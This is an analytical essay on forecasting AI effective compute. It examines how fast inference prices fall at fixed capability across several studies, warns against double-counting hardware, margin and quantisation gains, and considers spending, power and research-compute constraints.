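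The post removes the effect of hardware progress by comparing old and new models at the prices cloud companies charged for them in mid-2025, when all of them ran on current hardware. It concentrates on open models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The result still depends on the method. Prices fell by a factor of about 12 per year when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by benchmark score and followed the cheapest in each group, but by a factor of 3 to 4 per year when they fitted one regression to all the models.

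Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, use historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculate what each model charged to complete a whole benchmark. They then estimate how fast that price fell at a constant score:

ln(benchmark price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of the best-value open models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. The researchers attribute a factor of 1.43 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of 3.2 to algorithms.

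The researchers' divisor is slightly wrong because they treat Rahman's 30% as a yearly fall in cost, when it is a yearly gain in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5 times a year, compared with their 3.2. This error matters less than the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval around their estimate runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

The choice of models matters even more. When every open model is included, rather than only those that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the GPQA price fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Adjusting for hardware leaves no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for speed or other abilities. That is plausible, but it means the threefold annual rate describes the best-value models rather than the typical one.

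The hardware adjustment may also be too small. In SemiAnalysis' benchmarks, tokens per dollar rose several times more between Nvidia's chip generations than peak speed per dollar did. Dividing by the gain in peak speed therefore counts the rest of that hardware progress as algorithmic progress.

None of these inference estimates directly measures training efficiency. A developer can lower the price of inference by training a small model for much longer than usual so that it matches a larger one, but this uses extra training computation.

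### Falling prices for a fixed capability

Estimates are much higher when they cover the total fall in the price of a given level of AI performance. Including closed models, Gundlach and colleagues find that the price falls 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI's estimate is higher still. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks has become 47% cheaper every quarter since 2023. Over a year, the price falls to 0.53^4, or about 8% of its starting level, a 13-fold fall.

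*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) says the price of AI fell six times faster than the price of computing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing data stop in 2001. The claim still holds with Epoch AI's own figure of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, which gives almost the same ratio in logarithms, 6.4.

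The 13-fold rate is an average over a capability's life. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the price of a new frontier capability falls 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) after two years. The Epoch researchers suggest that the decline slows because a new capability commands a scarcity premium, which competition then removes. The slower rate is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for open models, as one would expect if much of the early fall comes from shrinking margins.

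A broader price index shows far less progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses the hedonic method that Byrne and his co-authors applied to processors, and measures quality on a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), so a dollar went about 1.7 times as far each year. The whole fall came in 2025. GPU rents rose for much of the period from January to July 2026, which may partly explain why the index stopped falling, though Zhu doesn't test this.

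Roodman follows whichever model is cheapest at a given score, while Zhu tracks the list prices of all models on sale and weights them equally, regardless of use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, prices fall faster when weighted by tokens sold, at about 21-fold a year. Zhu's slow rate may therefore reflect the prices of models that few people buy more than what the typical customer pays.

Price per token can also mislead because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, which use more tokens per task. The price of a completed task may therefore fall more slowly than the price per token. Zhu tried to measure this but has withdrawn the result reported in the paper's first version, and the current data are consistent with either a fall or a rise. Those data use token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, and applied to every earlier month.

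Although a given level of capability has become cheaper, the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. With the cost of the test held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Some of the apparent progress in AI therefore came from spending more on each answer.

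### Counting the same gain twice

The fall in the price of a fixed capability already includes better hardware:

fall in price = hardware gain × algorithmic gain × fall in the seller's margin

If the price keeps falling tenfold a year, it will fall 100,000-fold over five years. That figure already includes hardware gains, so a forecaster who attributes it all to algorithmic progress and then multiplies by a threefold hardware gain counts hardware twice and gets 300,000.

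Mistaking lower margins for technical progress is a bigger error. On the mathematics problems, the annual factor by which prices fell was 2.5 times as large for all models as for open models, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to competition. Over five years, a factor of 2.5 compounds to almost 100. The gap can't keep growing at that rate for long, because sellers have limited margins to cut. Its size is also uncertain, since the factor was only 1.15 a year on GPQA Diamond.

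Low-precision arithmetic is also easy to count twice. TPP includes a chip's extra FP4 speed, while the forum post counts quantisation (storing a model's numbers in fewer bits) as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who combines the two can avoid this by using FP16 speed for the hardware or excluding quantisation from algorithmic progress.

### Whether this makes threefold too low

These figures are good evidence that hardware alone understates the growth of effective compute, but not that price-performance will more than triple. Effective compute could rise about 729-fold over five years if hardware improved threefold and algorithms improved by a factor of 3 each year, or if hardware improved only twofold and algorithms improved by a factor of 3.25 each year. Algorithmic progress is uncertain enough that the same total is consistent with any plausible hardware gain.

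The supercomputer data bear on the threefold baseline because they allow speed to be compared with cost. Dividing the growth rate of speed by that of cost gives a 3.9-fold gain in price-performance over five years, but small errors in either rate change the result a lot. If speed grew between 2.4 and 2.7 times a year and cost between 1.85 and 1.95 times (the values that round to 1.9), the five-year gain could be from 2.8-fold to 6.6-fold. This mildly supports expecting more than a threefold gain, but it isn't precise enough to establish threefold as a floor.

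### If spending stops growing

Spending can't keep growing at its recent rate indefinitely. If the cost of the leading supercomputer kept growing by a factor of 1.9 a year after 2030, it would reach about $5 trillion by 2035. Power may run short sooner, and Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses, though developers could split a training run between several sites.

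The growth in Dean's forecast can't continue indefinitely, because a company that already uses 20% of the world's AI chips can increase its share 1.5-fold a year for only four years before it has all of them. Dean also expected growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, as AI chips take up more of TSMC's most advanced production lines.

These limits may still be some years away. Epoch AI argued in August 2026, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human workers on the longest tasks the models can complete half the time. If that is right, customers have good reason to keep paying for the models.

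When spending levels off, hardware will matter more to forecasts of AI compute. With a flat budget, the speed of leading supercomputers would grow 1.32-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and all of that growth would come from price-performance. An error in the hardware forecast, negligible while budgets grow rapidly, would then carry over fully into the forecast of physical computation.

### If algorithms depend on compute

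Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require chips. Dean expected the leading company to raise the share of its compute spent on research experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, because he thought a shortage of compute for them would increasingly hold back research. If he is right, algorithmic efficiency depends partly on the supply of compute, so a forecaster can't simply multiply it in as an independent factor.

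This is a serious problem for the 729-fold example, which assumes a flat budget. Researchers observed algorithms improving about three times a year while the leading systems were growing 2.5 times a year. Suppose, as an extreme case, that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth of computation, measured in logarithms. With a flat budget and hardware that triples in five years, computation grows only 1.246 times a year, which is 24% of the earlier pace:

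algorithmic gain per year = 3^0.24 = 1.30

Over five years, algorithms would then improve 3.7-fold and effective compute would rise only 11-fold. The true figure should be higher, since researchers with a fixed number of chips would presumably still find some algorithmic improvements. But in this case a hardware forecast affects the total twice, through the chips themselves and through the experiments they make possible. If price-performance doubled instead of tripling, the total would fall from 11-fold to about 5-fold.
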